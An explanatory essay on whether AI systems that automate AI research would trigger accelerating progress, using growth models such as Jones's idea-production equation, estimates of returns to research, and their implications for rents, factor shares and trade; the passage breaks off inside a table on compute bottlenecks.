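# Would AI that can develop AI make machine intelligence abundant, and what would that do to ownership and trade?

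## The claim and the economic ideas behind it

AI research is the work of designing, training and testing artificial intelligence systems. Until recently people did nearly all of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and that at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, AI completed 26 percent of research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. If AI systems come to do most of this work, the economic effects could reach far beyond the companies concerned. The argument that they would has four links:

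1. AI systems do most AI research.
2. AI progress then accelerates.
3. Machine intelligence becomes cheap and plentiful.
4. Ownership of income, and trade, change as a result.

Each link needs the one before it, at least in this argument, but does not follow from it.

### Origins of the argument

The first two links go back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever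 make". The argument leaves open how large each improvement would be, how long it would take and how much it would cost.

The phrase now has more than one meaning. Chan and colleagues use it for AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for the mathematical case in which capability reaches infinity in finite time. They also trace the term "recursive self-improvement" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who popularised it in 2001 and 2008 and plausibly coined it. Yudkowsky expected a process that improves itself to "either flatline or blow up", as quoted in the entry *Recursive self-improvement* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

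*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment, whose return is the new thinking ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. The paper's illustration is a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies away if it leads to fewer. In the pile that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, that average was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky claimed only that the outcome of self-improvement also depends on a quantity nobody had measured, not that intelligence behaves like uranium.

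In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computers run copies of scanned human brains, so that buying a computer is in effect hiring a skilled worker. He found that the world economy would double in a matter of months. But as Yudkowsky points out, the model contains no machine smarter than a person. In 2017 Aghion, Jones and Jones applied growth theory directly to self-improvement in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which treats AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the spinning jenny. They asked what happens when machines take over tasks in making goods, and then in producing ideas. Cunningham and colleagues regard that paper as the foundation of the economic literature on self-improving AI.

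### Where the chain can break

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues show that even with AI doing all of the research, progress could slow if improvements became harder to find faster than the AI workforce grew. Chan and colleagues consider an explosion possible but name other obstacles: limited data and compute (the processing capacity of chips), tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can take three months or more. Regulation or slow adoption could also keep companies from automating research even after machines can match people at the same cost.

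Accelerating AI progress may also fail to make machine intelligence plentiful for the work most of the economy needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which raise output in general. Progress can accelerate if only the narrow capabilities feed back into research. Early gains are therefore likely in areas where a computer can quickly check whether an answer works, such as software and mathematics, while other kinds of work could lag far behind. A shortage of chips or electricity could also limit supply, however good the algorithms.

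Even if machine intelligence becomes cheap, the effect on incomes could be modest. Aghion, Jones and Jones calculate that machine computation became about a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. In their account, growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve, and arithmetic was no longer scarce.

AI can also become cheap without this chain. Human researchers can make models more efficient, and manufacturers can build more chips. Neither requires self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. A falling price is therefore weak evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

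### Copying, cost and rent

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. A chip is rival because capacity used for one job is unavailable for others. A trained model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, are non-rival. They are stored as a file, and copying it takes nothing away from anyone who already has it.

Ideas are non-rival too, so in growth theory, twice as many workers and factories can produce about twice as much using the same ideas. If the stock of ideas also doubles, output more than doubles. In the models of Aghion and colleagues, full automation of research has such strong effects because it replaces researchers, whose number is limited, with machines, which an economy can keep building.

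A non-rival good can still cost money to use. A developer can keep the model file secret and sell only the use of it. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the parameters, anyone with enough compute can run a copy but must still pay for the compute.

AI has fixed and marginal costs. Fixed costs stay the same however much the producer sells, and the main one for AI is training. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, which for AI is mostly inference, or running a finished model to get work out of it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as a form of capital that is expensive to develop but cheap to replicate, so a developer can often serve millions of users "at minimal additional cost". *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) interprets the research as showing that marginal cost is not zero, because users keep paying for inference, maintenance and human oversight.

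The cost of machine intelligence also depends on whether one counts the hardware. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) distinguishes full cost, which includes paying off the chips, from marginal cost, which leaves them out once the owner has bought them. An owner of paid-off chips gains by selling at any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep, but nobody would build a new data centre to sell at that price. Abundance, in the sense of a price close to the cost of the chips and energy used, is therefore a claim about full cost over the long run, though a glut of old chips could push prices lower for a while. The paper also identifies memory as a physical limit. A model produces text in small pieces, and the chip has to reread the model's active parameters from memory for each one, so memory speed caps the output.

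A supplier who sells at marginal cost never recovers the cost of training. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) gives the condition for training a model as (p − c) × U ≥ F, where p is the price of a unit of use, c is its marginal cost, U is the expected sales over the model's lifetime (discounted to present value) and F is the cost of training. A supplier who earns two dollars above marginal cost on each unit will spend one billion dollars on training only if it expects discounted sales of at least 500 million units.

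Rent is income from owning something scarce, above what it takes to keep that thing in use. Once a model exists, the whole margin between price and marginal cost is rent by this definition, because the model would keep running without it. Before the training run, only income beyond F counts as surplus, because the developer needs the prospect of the rest to justify building the model. People looking at the same profits can therefore disagree about whether a developer is overcharging. If several companies have equally good models, competition narrows their margins, and some of the rent may shift to the owners of memory factories or power stations.

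### Elasticity, substitution and factor shares

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. If the elasticity of research output to compute is 0.5, then 10 percent more compute yields about 5 percent more research. The elasticities around a feedback loop multiply. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes a model 2 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability adds 0.3 percent to the flow of new improvements. The loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues use products like this to test for self-sustaining acceleration.

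The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. It affects both how much output grows when one input becomes plentiful and who receives the income. The table shows an invented economy that uses only machine labour (M) and human labour (H). The two begin in equal amounts, and each earns half of all income. Machine labour then grows a hundredfold while human labour stays the same, and competitive markets pay each input according to what one more unit of it would add to output.

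| Elasticity of substitution | Output formula | Total output | Share going to machine owners | Total income of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 / (1/M + 1/H) | 2 times | 1% | 3.9 times |
| 1 | √(M × H) | 10 times | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | (√M + √H)² | 30 times | 91% | 5.5 times |

When the elasticity is 0.5, human labour is a bottleneck because it stays scarce and limits output. Even an infinite supply of machines could at most double output, and nearly all the income goes to workers. When the elasticity is 2, machines can largely replace human labour, output rises thirtyfold, and machine owners receive most of the income.

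Economists call the shares of income that go to workers and to owners of capital the labour share and the capital share, or together, factor shares. In the last row of the table, the labour share falls from 50 to 9 percent while workers' income rises more than fivefold, so a falling share need not mean falling pay. But pay can also fall when automation moves machines into tasks that people used to do. The table leaves out this effect because it holds fixed the set of tasks that machines can do.

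Aghion and colleagues model that process with an elasticity below one. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, until they do almost everything. Capital's share of national income still levels off at about one third, leaving about two thirds for workers, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. This result requires that automation be the only kind of technical progress, and if automation is fast enough, the capital share can approach 100 percent instead.

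### More copies, cheaper copies and more capable systems

Writers who predict abundant machine intelligence may mean different things by it, one of which is a very large number of AI workers. Leading AI developers now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at about today's running costs, one such developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

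Another is a reduction in the compute each copy needs. If a model needs half the compute for a task, its owner can run twice as many copies on the same chips or do the same work on half of them. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), observes that several recent models of an intelligence explosion describe this kind of gain, and suggests "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" as better names. In those models, a given amount of compute supports a growing number of AI researchers without making them more intelligent.

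Greater capability is different again, because a more capable system may be able to do things that no number of weaker copies could do together. Some models are built on the assumption that quantity can make up for quality at a fixed rate, but how far it can is disputed. One of the scenarios Yudkowsky sets out is a "fizzle", in which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one would, because the easy discoveries are gone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a "country of geniuses", which combines high ability with huge numbers. In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the policy research group EIG responds that economies have already added a great many researchers, which complicates the simple prediction that more researchers bring more growth.

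Cheaper copies of an existing system compete with the people who already do its kind of work, which pushes down the price of that work. A system that can do something new may be scarce at first, and its owner can charge for it. The owner of the leading model could therefore earn large rents while the previous year's model becomes almost free.

### Two arguments for free trade

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less other output to make that good than other producers would, even if one of them is better at making everything. Economists since David Ricardo have used the idea to explain why trade can benefit both sides even when one is worse at everything. In debates about AI, it supports two separate conclusions.

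One question is whether people could still earn a living by trading with AI. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can). They can therefore specialise and trade with it, becoming more productive as the AI workforce grows. *On comparative advantage and AGI* responds to this kind of argument that comparative advantage shows who should do which task to maximise output, but not what anyone earns, so a person could have a comparative advantage in something and still be unable to live on the pay. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* goes further, arguing that the theory rests on simplifying assumptions that fail once AI is strong enough. Calling a machine a trading partner is also awkward, because whatever it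 earns belongs to its owner.

The other conclusion is that a country gains by buying AI from whoever makes it most cheaply and putting its own workers and capital to other uses. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* restates the usual case for this, that trade on balance benefits the countries on both sides. But the same article notes that poor countries have caught up with rich ones because their cheap labour was valuable to the rich. If machines do that work in the rich countries, the poor ones have less to sell in return for the AI they import. Aghion and colleagues also raise the possibility that poorer countries might be unable to borrow enough to buy the most capable machines and would fall further behind.

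Either conclusion could be right without the other. A country that imports cheap AI translation may be richer in total even though its translators are worse off, because the argument about countries is about the sum of gains and losses across the population. And workers might keep good wages even in a country that pays much of its income to foreign owners of AI.

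## Growth theory on AI that does AI research

Yudkowsky gave no formula for the return on self-improvement. He looked for clues to its size in the evolution of the human brain, the improvement of chips and the history of chess programs, and proposed that each side of the debate write down its return curve and state which curves history had already ruled out. Economists already had roughly this kind of curve from their long study of how research effort turns into better technology, and in the past decade several of them have replaced the researchers in their models with AI systems. In these models, Yudkowsky's question becomes a comparison of two numbers.

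### Jones's equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In models of AI research, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of capability needs half as much compute. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how much A rises per month or year. L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ (delta) reflects how productive each one is.

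The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them multiplies progress by only about 1.5 (2^0.6), because some of them work on the same idea and all of them spend time coordinating.

The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × L^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers is fixed, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 29 percent. A fixed research staff therefore cannot sustain even steady exponential growth. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially because exponential population growth kept increasing the supply of researchers.

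When research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency grows at λ/β times that rate. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, it is 1.2.

### AI in the researchers' place

Now suppose that AI does all of the research. The amount of research labour then depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run. If C is compute, that amount is C × A, because a model that needs half the compute can run in twice as many copies. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives:

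dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). Better algorithms make the next improvement harder to find (the −β in the exponent), but they also add researchers (the λ). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress keeps accelerating without additional chips or people. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, progress slows even though AI does all the work.

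The amount of compute affects how fast progress is, but not whether it speeds up or slows down. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of chips makes progress about 50 percent faster at every level of efficiency, but a process that was slowing down keeps slowing down. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion from a different model, and adds that rapid progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI research has begun to amplify itself. It isn't sufficient because a company can also progress quickly by spending a great deal.

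The same condition follows from the elasticities of Cunningham and colleagues. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of parallel loops add up. The direct loop from existing ideas to new ideas has a strength of 1 − β, and the loop through AI labour has a strength of λ. Progress accelerates if their sum exceeds one, which means that λ exceeds β.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it, so a small difference between β and λ has large effects after many doublings. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 4 × 2^(β−λ) months.

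| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 4 months | 7.5 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 30 months | 40 months | 56 months |
| Twenty doublings in total | 45 months | 80 months | 167 months |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain. In the first column, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 60 months. Economists call the point where a model's growth reaches infinity in finite time a singularity. Early on, however, the columns look much alike. After three doublings, the accelerating path is less than two months ahead of the slowing one, a gap that noisy data could easily hide.

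*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites world population growth as a rough precedent for the loop. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people produced more food, but they also found better ways to farm, so each doubling of the population more than doubled what it could produce. Forethought adds that returns eventually diminish more steeply in any such process, so the acceleration is only the early part of an S-shaped curve.

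### Research sectors that feed one another

Jones's equation includes one kind of technology, but AI progress also depends on better chips, the factories that make them and the money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. "Explosive" here means faster than exponential.

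The model has two kinds of feedback. In the technological kind, better AI software can help design chips, and better chips can run more of the AI systems that improve the software. In the economic kind, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh diminishing returns.

With several sectors, the test for acceleration needs a matrix that shows how strongly each technology affects the flow of improvements in every other. The table gives an invented example with two sectors, software and chips. Both have a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.5, and both use the same AI labour, which grows with the quality of the software and the chips.

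| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better | Both 1% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow of software improvements | +0.8% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| Flow of chip improvements | +0.3% | +0.8% | +1.1% |

If only software improves, a 1 percent gain raises the flow of new software improvements by 0.8 percent. The flow rises by less than the level, so growth slows. The same is true of chips. But when both improve by 1 percent, both flows rise by 1.1 percent, and growth in both sectors accelerates. The 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix. When the sectors are unequal, the technologies must improve in a particular ratio for the flows to rise in that same ratio. The eigenvalue is then the percentage rise in each flow for each 1 percent improvement in its technology. Growth accelerates when the eigenvalue exceeds one.

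For sectors that all draw on the same AI labour in this way, the eigenvalue test is equivalent to adding up their returns to research. Each sector in the table has returns of 0.6, too low on its own, but the sum is 1.2. Forethought uses this shortcut for three loops: AI that improves software, AI that designs better chips, and AI and robots that build more chips. The group guesses there is a 50 percent chance of acceleration with the software loop alone and about a 90 percent chance with all three, leaving aside human efforts to slow it down. All three loops would weaken together if extra intelligence turned out to add little to research.

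Spending on compute and data can make growth accelerate even when the returns to research are too low to do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues work out a case in which compute and data grow in proportion to output. Growth then accelerates if the returns to research and several other terms add up to more than one. Suppose that the returns are 0.8, that 1 percent more capability raises output by 0.3 percent, and that 1 percent more training compute and data raises capability by 0.7 percent. The loop through output adds 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, which brings the total to 1.01, and extra compute for running experiments would add more. Output here can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. The loop already runs within companies, since better models bring in revenue that buys chips. It would be slower across the whole economy, and the condition shows only whether growth accelerates, not how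 soon.

In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. The 5 percent can matter because the feedback loops reinforce one another, so a system already near the threshold for a singularity needs little more automation to cross it. This result is important for the economics of AI because it implies that software could take off while people still do nearly all the work of designing and making chips.

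The six-year figure comes from a simulation that assumes full automation of software research, and it depends on the trends to which the simulation was fitted, so it is not a forecast of when this will happen. Aghion and colleagues raised the obvious economic objection that essential tasks which resist automation hold back the whole. Davidson and colleagues reply that these bottlenecks do not overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The disagreement is then about the speed of automation, and a pause in it would bring the bottlenecks back.

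The same mathematics applies to companies. Burtsev treats each AI developer as a loop that also benefits from the others' discoveries, through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. If two developers each have an internal strength of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from its rival, their combined strength is 1.1. Together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone, so measurements inside a single company could miss it.

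### Acceleration without infinity

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that the standard equations make a singularity look much easier to reach than it is, because they leave out the time each round of improvement takes. No real quantity of chips or software would become infinite in a singularity, and Ord doubts that anyone working with these models thinks it would.

Part of the trouble is the form of the equation. When the flow of improvements depends on A raised to some power, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. If dA/dt instead equals A × log(A), the growth rate keeps rising forever, but A remains finite at any given time. Ord thinks this form could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew, say because they learned from one another's results. He considers this case minor on its own, since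 even mild duplication of effort would push growth out of this narrow range.

The range widens once a growth model includes the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. Jones's equation treats feedback as continuous, so every gain immediately starts to speed up research. In practice, rewriting the software around an AI model can take seconds, improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips could take decades. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however quickly the gains grow.

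Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and gains to add up to more than any limit. An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. In it, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that computer speed becomes infinite after four years. But if the generations take a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total time has no limit and there is no singularity, even if A grows enormously in every generation.

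In Fermi's nuclear pile, the time between neutron generations hardly changed, so output kept doubling at the same pace instead of doubling in two minutes, then one, then thirty seconds.

The example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5 also changes if improvements take effect only once every three months. Starting from the same pace, efficiency rises about 120-fold in 30 months, compared with about a thousandfold in the continuous version. At 60 months, when the continuous version reaches infinity, efficiency has risen about 220,000-fold. Growth is still accelerating at that point, but efficiency never reaches infinity.

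Ord finds it especially plausible that progress will start at the exponential pace set by human researchers and accelerate as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time can fall no further, progress would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as efficiency or intelligence approaches a ceiling. The ceiling could be the limit of current chips, of neural networks or of the available data, and might lie far below the physical limits of intelligence.

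This objection casts serious doubt on any date that a model gives for a singularity, including the one within six years, but much less doubt on the claim that AI progress could accelerate. In Burtsev's model, a longer delay limits how quickly gains can build on one another but does not change the threshold for self-amplification. If each gain leads to 1.2 further gains and the cycle takes three months, an extra gain cannot double in less than about 11 months, however much a developer spends on research. Ord himself warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would matter for the cost of machine intelligence whether or not the growth curve has a singularity.

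The objection also implies that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth ends in a singularity, because that depends on the whole future course of the process. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 percent, the standard equation would suggest that infinity was near, but growth that continued in that pattern would never reach it. Ord still counts an elasticity above one as some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants AI companies to report their generation times.

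### What accelerates

More efficient algorithms do not necessarily make AI more economically useful. Ord points out that even with unlimited computing power, today's kinds of AI system might not excel at work whose quality nobody can score cleanly. Cunningham and colleagues make this precise by distinguishing narrow from broad capabilities. In their model, broad capabilities benefit from better algorithms but do not contribute to further algorithmic progress.

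Whether the broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each algorithmic gain reaches them, and on whether that pass-through changes. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the loop has a total strength of 1.1, and algorithms accelerate. If each 1 percent gain in efficiency also reduces the pass-through by 0.2 percent, the relevant sum for broad capabilities is 1.1 − 0.2, or 0.9. They keep improving, but at a falling rate, while progress in algorithms speeds up. This could happen if more computing power were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while other kinds of work depended on data that remained scarce.

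The separation between narrow and broad progress need not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system working towards higher benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and to keep learning while in use. That would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Theory cannot determine how likely this discovery is, and the two kinds of capability are less cleanly divided in reality than in the model.

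Acceleration can also stop within AI research itself. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Reducing that process's compute by a factor of a hundred cuts the total by almost half. Reducing it by a factor of a million saves hardly any more, because the other process still uses as much compute as before. Progress speeds up at first and then stalls, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Progress can also stall because there is little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50 percent of the best possible speed, its speed can at most double.

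Within AI research too, they expect the largest boost where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and a smaller one where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of model. A spurt of progress could therefore look like the start of an explosion, but it would become one only if AI could also speed up the parts of research that had been holding progress back.

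A fixed supply of compute may also limit how much AI labour better algorithms can add, because some algorithms help only in very large training runs. Jones's equation omits this limit, so it implies that better algorithms keep adding AI labour even if nobody builds another chip. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop raising capability once it reaches the most that the available training compute can support. An AI system that improved its algorithms on a fixed set of chips would then soon stop becoming more capable. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a counterargument, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected ever more compute. With a fixed supply, researchers or their AI successors would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories do today.

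### Efficiency, capability and abundance

Substituting L = CA assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI progress into two parts that cannot replace each other.

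In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary to some degree. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is AI's output per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

If AI becomes rapidly more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit research output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI can do half of them, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise output above four times what the human researchers would produce alone. The limit is 100 times if AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, and 10,000 times if it can do 99 percent. It rises so steeply because people concentrate their effort on the few tasks that remain.

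Gains in capability alone fail for a different reason. A fixed stock of chips running equally efficient models supplies a fixed amount of labour. If the chips supply the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to a company with 1,000 human ones, the company has the equivalent of 2,000 researchers whether AI can do half of the tasks or nearly all of them. AI that learns new tasks spreads the same labour over more of them. Only efficiency gains add researchers, so they play the role that population growth plays in Jones's theory.

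An explosion therefore requires two conditions. For efficiency, λ must exceed β, if A measures efficiency as before. For capability, the share of tasks left to people must shrink fast enough. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, at least a quarter of the remaining human tasks must be automated each time efficiency doubles, but AI never has to take over all of them. Earlier models mostly assumed complete automation, whereas in this one the outcome depends on the speed of automation, which is easier to observe.

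When Tadepalli fitted the model to data, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulated cases, and efficiency was the weaker of the two factors in 80 percent. The 49 percent figure reflects uncertain inputs, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, one of the most serious possible bottlenecks. It counts superhuman skill at a task, such as choosing what to investigate, only as a gain in efficiency on that task, which may understate what a much better researcher could do. Ord's objection also applies, because the model treats acceleration and a singularity as the same event.

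The division between efficiency and capability matters for abundance because efficiency here means how little compute AI needs to do a task at a given quality. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion cannot happen unless the compute needed for machine research labour falls quickly. The model therefore rules out AI that improves itself explosively but still needs a lot of compute for the work it already does, at least when that work is research. But efficiency could rise quickly while capability lags. Machine intelligence would then be plentiful without an intelligence explosion, because AI would need very little compute for the tasks it can do, though people would remain essential for the rest.

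If capability instead grew much faster than computing capacity, AI might be able to do almost any research task but only in limited amounts. Developers would have to ration their chips between uses, and the chips' owners could earn large rents.

Lower compute requirements do not guarantee lower prices either. Tadepalli's model contains no market for chips. If each chip could do the work of many more researchers, developers would pay more for it, and higher chip prices could offset some of the savings for people who buy AI services. The size of this effect would depend on how quickly manufacturers could make more chips, which software research alone does not speed up.

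## Estimates from past research of how strong the feedback is

In Jones's equation, AI that does all the research speeds up its own progress if the returns to research, λ/β, exceed 1. Researchers can't observe λ or β directly, but they can estimate the ratio over a period of steady growth by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. If both triple every year, the returns are 1. If efficiency triples while effort doubles, they are about 1.6.

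People did nearly all of the research behind these numbers. Using them to predict what AI researchers would achieve means assuming, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that AI labour would build on existing ideas the same way human labour did.

### Returns across the economy and in software

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It compares research effort with technical progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and in the US economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that ideas get harder to find in these industries. The returns can still be above one when ideas get harder to find. For example, they are 2 if β is 0.5 and λ is 1.

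The returns do look low for the US economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho reused data from Bloom and colleagues in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, which gives returns of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues had estimated 0.32 using a slightly different method.

Erdil and colleagues doubt that the data can support strong conclusions. The two series rose so closely together that 67 years of figures provide about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would. The ratio of λ to β is easier to estimate, but only if research effort drives productivity, and the data provide only weak evidence that it does.

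Deciding what counts as research effort is also difficult. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the falling price of light because they could not add up the research behind the generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it. In a young field, the number of people working on the leading systems can grow much faster than the number in the whole field, because it starts from a lower base. Using the faster-growing number lowers the estimated returns.

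Software is closer to AI research than agriculture is. Erdil and colleagues studied the progress of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing time. Epoch AI, the research group where they worked, produced similar estimates for other kinds of software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) brings these estimates together. Tadepalli lists further estimates, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025).

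| Field | Returns to research | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | | Bloom and colleagues |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Data needed to learn by trial and error | 1.6 | | Epoch AI |
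| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | | Epoch AI |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the software estimates are above one, but most of their ranges include one. Forethought concludes that the returns are probably above one, partly because these estimates count only gains in efficiency. Research also gives AI new abilities, and counting those would raise the estimates. However, the image recognition estimates measure the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one.

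Tadepalli tries to measure the cost of using AI models, mainly from the price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a science test. Excluding the effect of better hardware, that price falls about 3.2-fold a year. Averaging this with three estimates based on training gives an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold a year, so the estimated returns are just above one. But the four estimates range from 9 percent a year to 3.2-fold a year. None of Tadepalli's simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

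### How fast a software-only acceleration would be

According to Tadepalli, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) gives a central estimate of 1.2 for the returns, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on image recognition.

Progress would be much faster at the top of that range than at the bottom. Forethought estimates that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that full automation would cut this to a month or two, because a company could run so many AI researchers. Suppose the first doubling takes one month, the chips stay fixed and no effort is duplicated, so that λ is 1. With returns of 1.2, efficiency then rises a thousandfold (ten doublings) in about six months. With returns of 3.6, the same gain takes eleven weeks. With returns of 0.4, efficiency rises only about eightfold in the first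 year, and the next doubling takes almost two years.

Progress can be fast even when it is slowing down. Forethought calculates that at returns of 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, perhaps similar to the current yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined. The returns therefore matter less for the first few months after full automation than for the years that follow. All of these figures assume that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would be as productive as human researchers whose stock of chips kept growing.

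### Compute for experiments

AI companies have given their researchers more chips every year, mostly to test ideas. If the extra chips caused part of the past progress, an estimate that counts only researchers overstates how much the researchers contributed. A sudden increase in AI labour, with no new chips, would then produce less progress than the estimate implies.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models research that needs both labour and compute for experiments, with a fixed supply of compute. The condition for acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

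| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β, as in the simpler model |
| Exactly 1 | λ × (labour's weight in research) > β |
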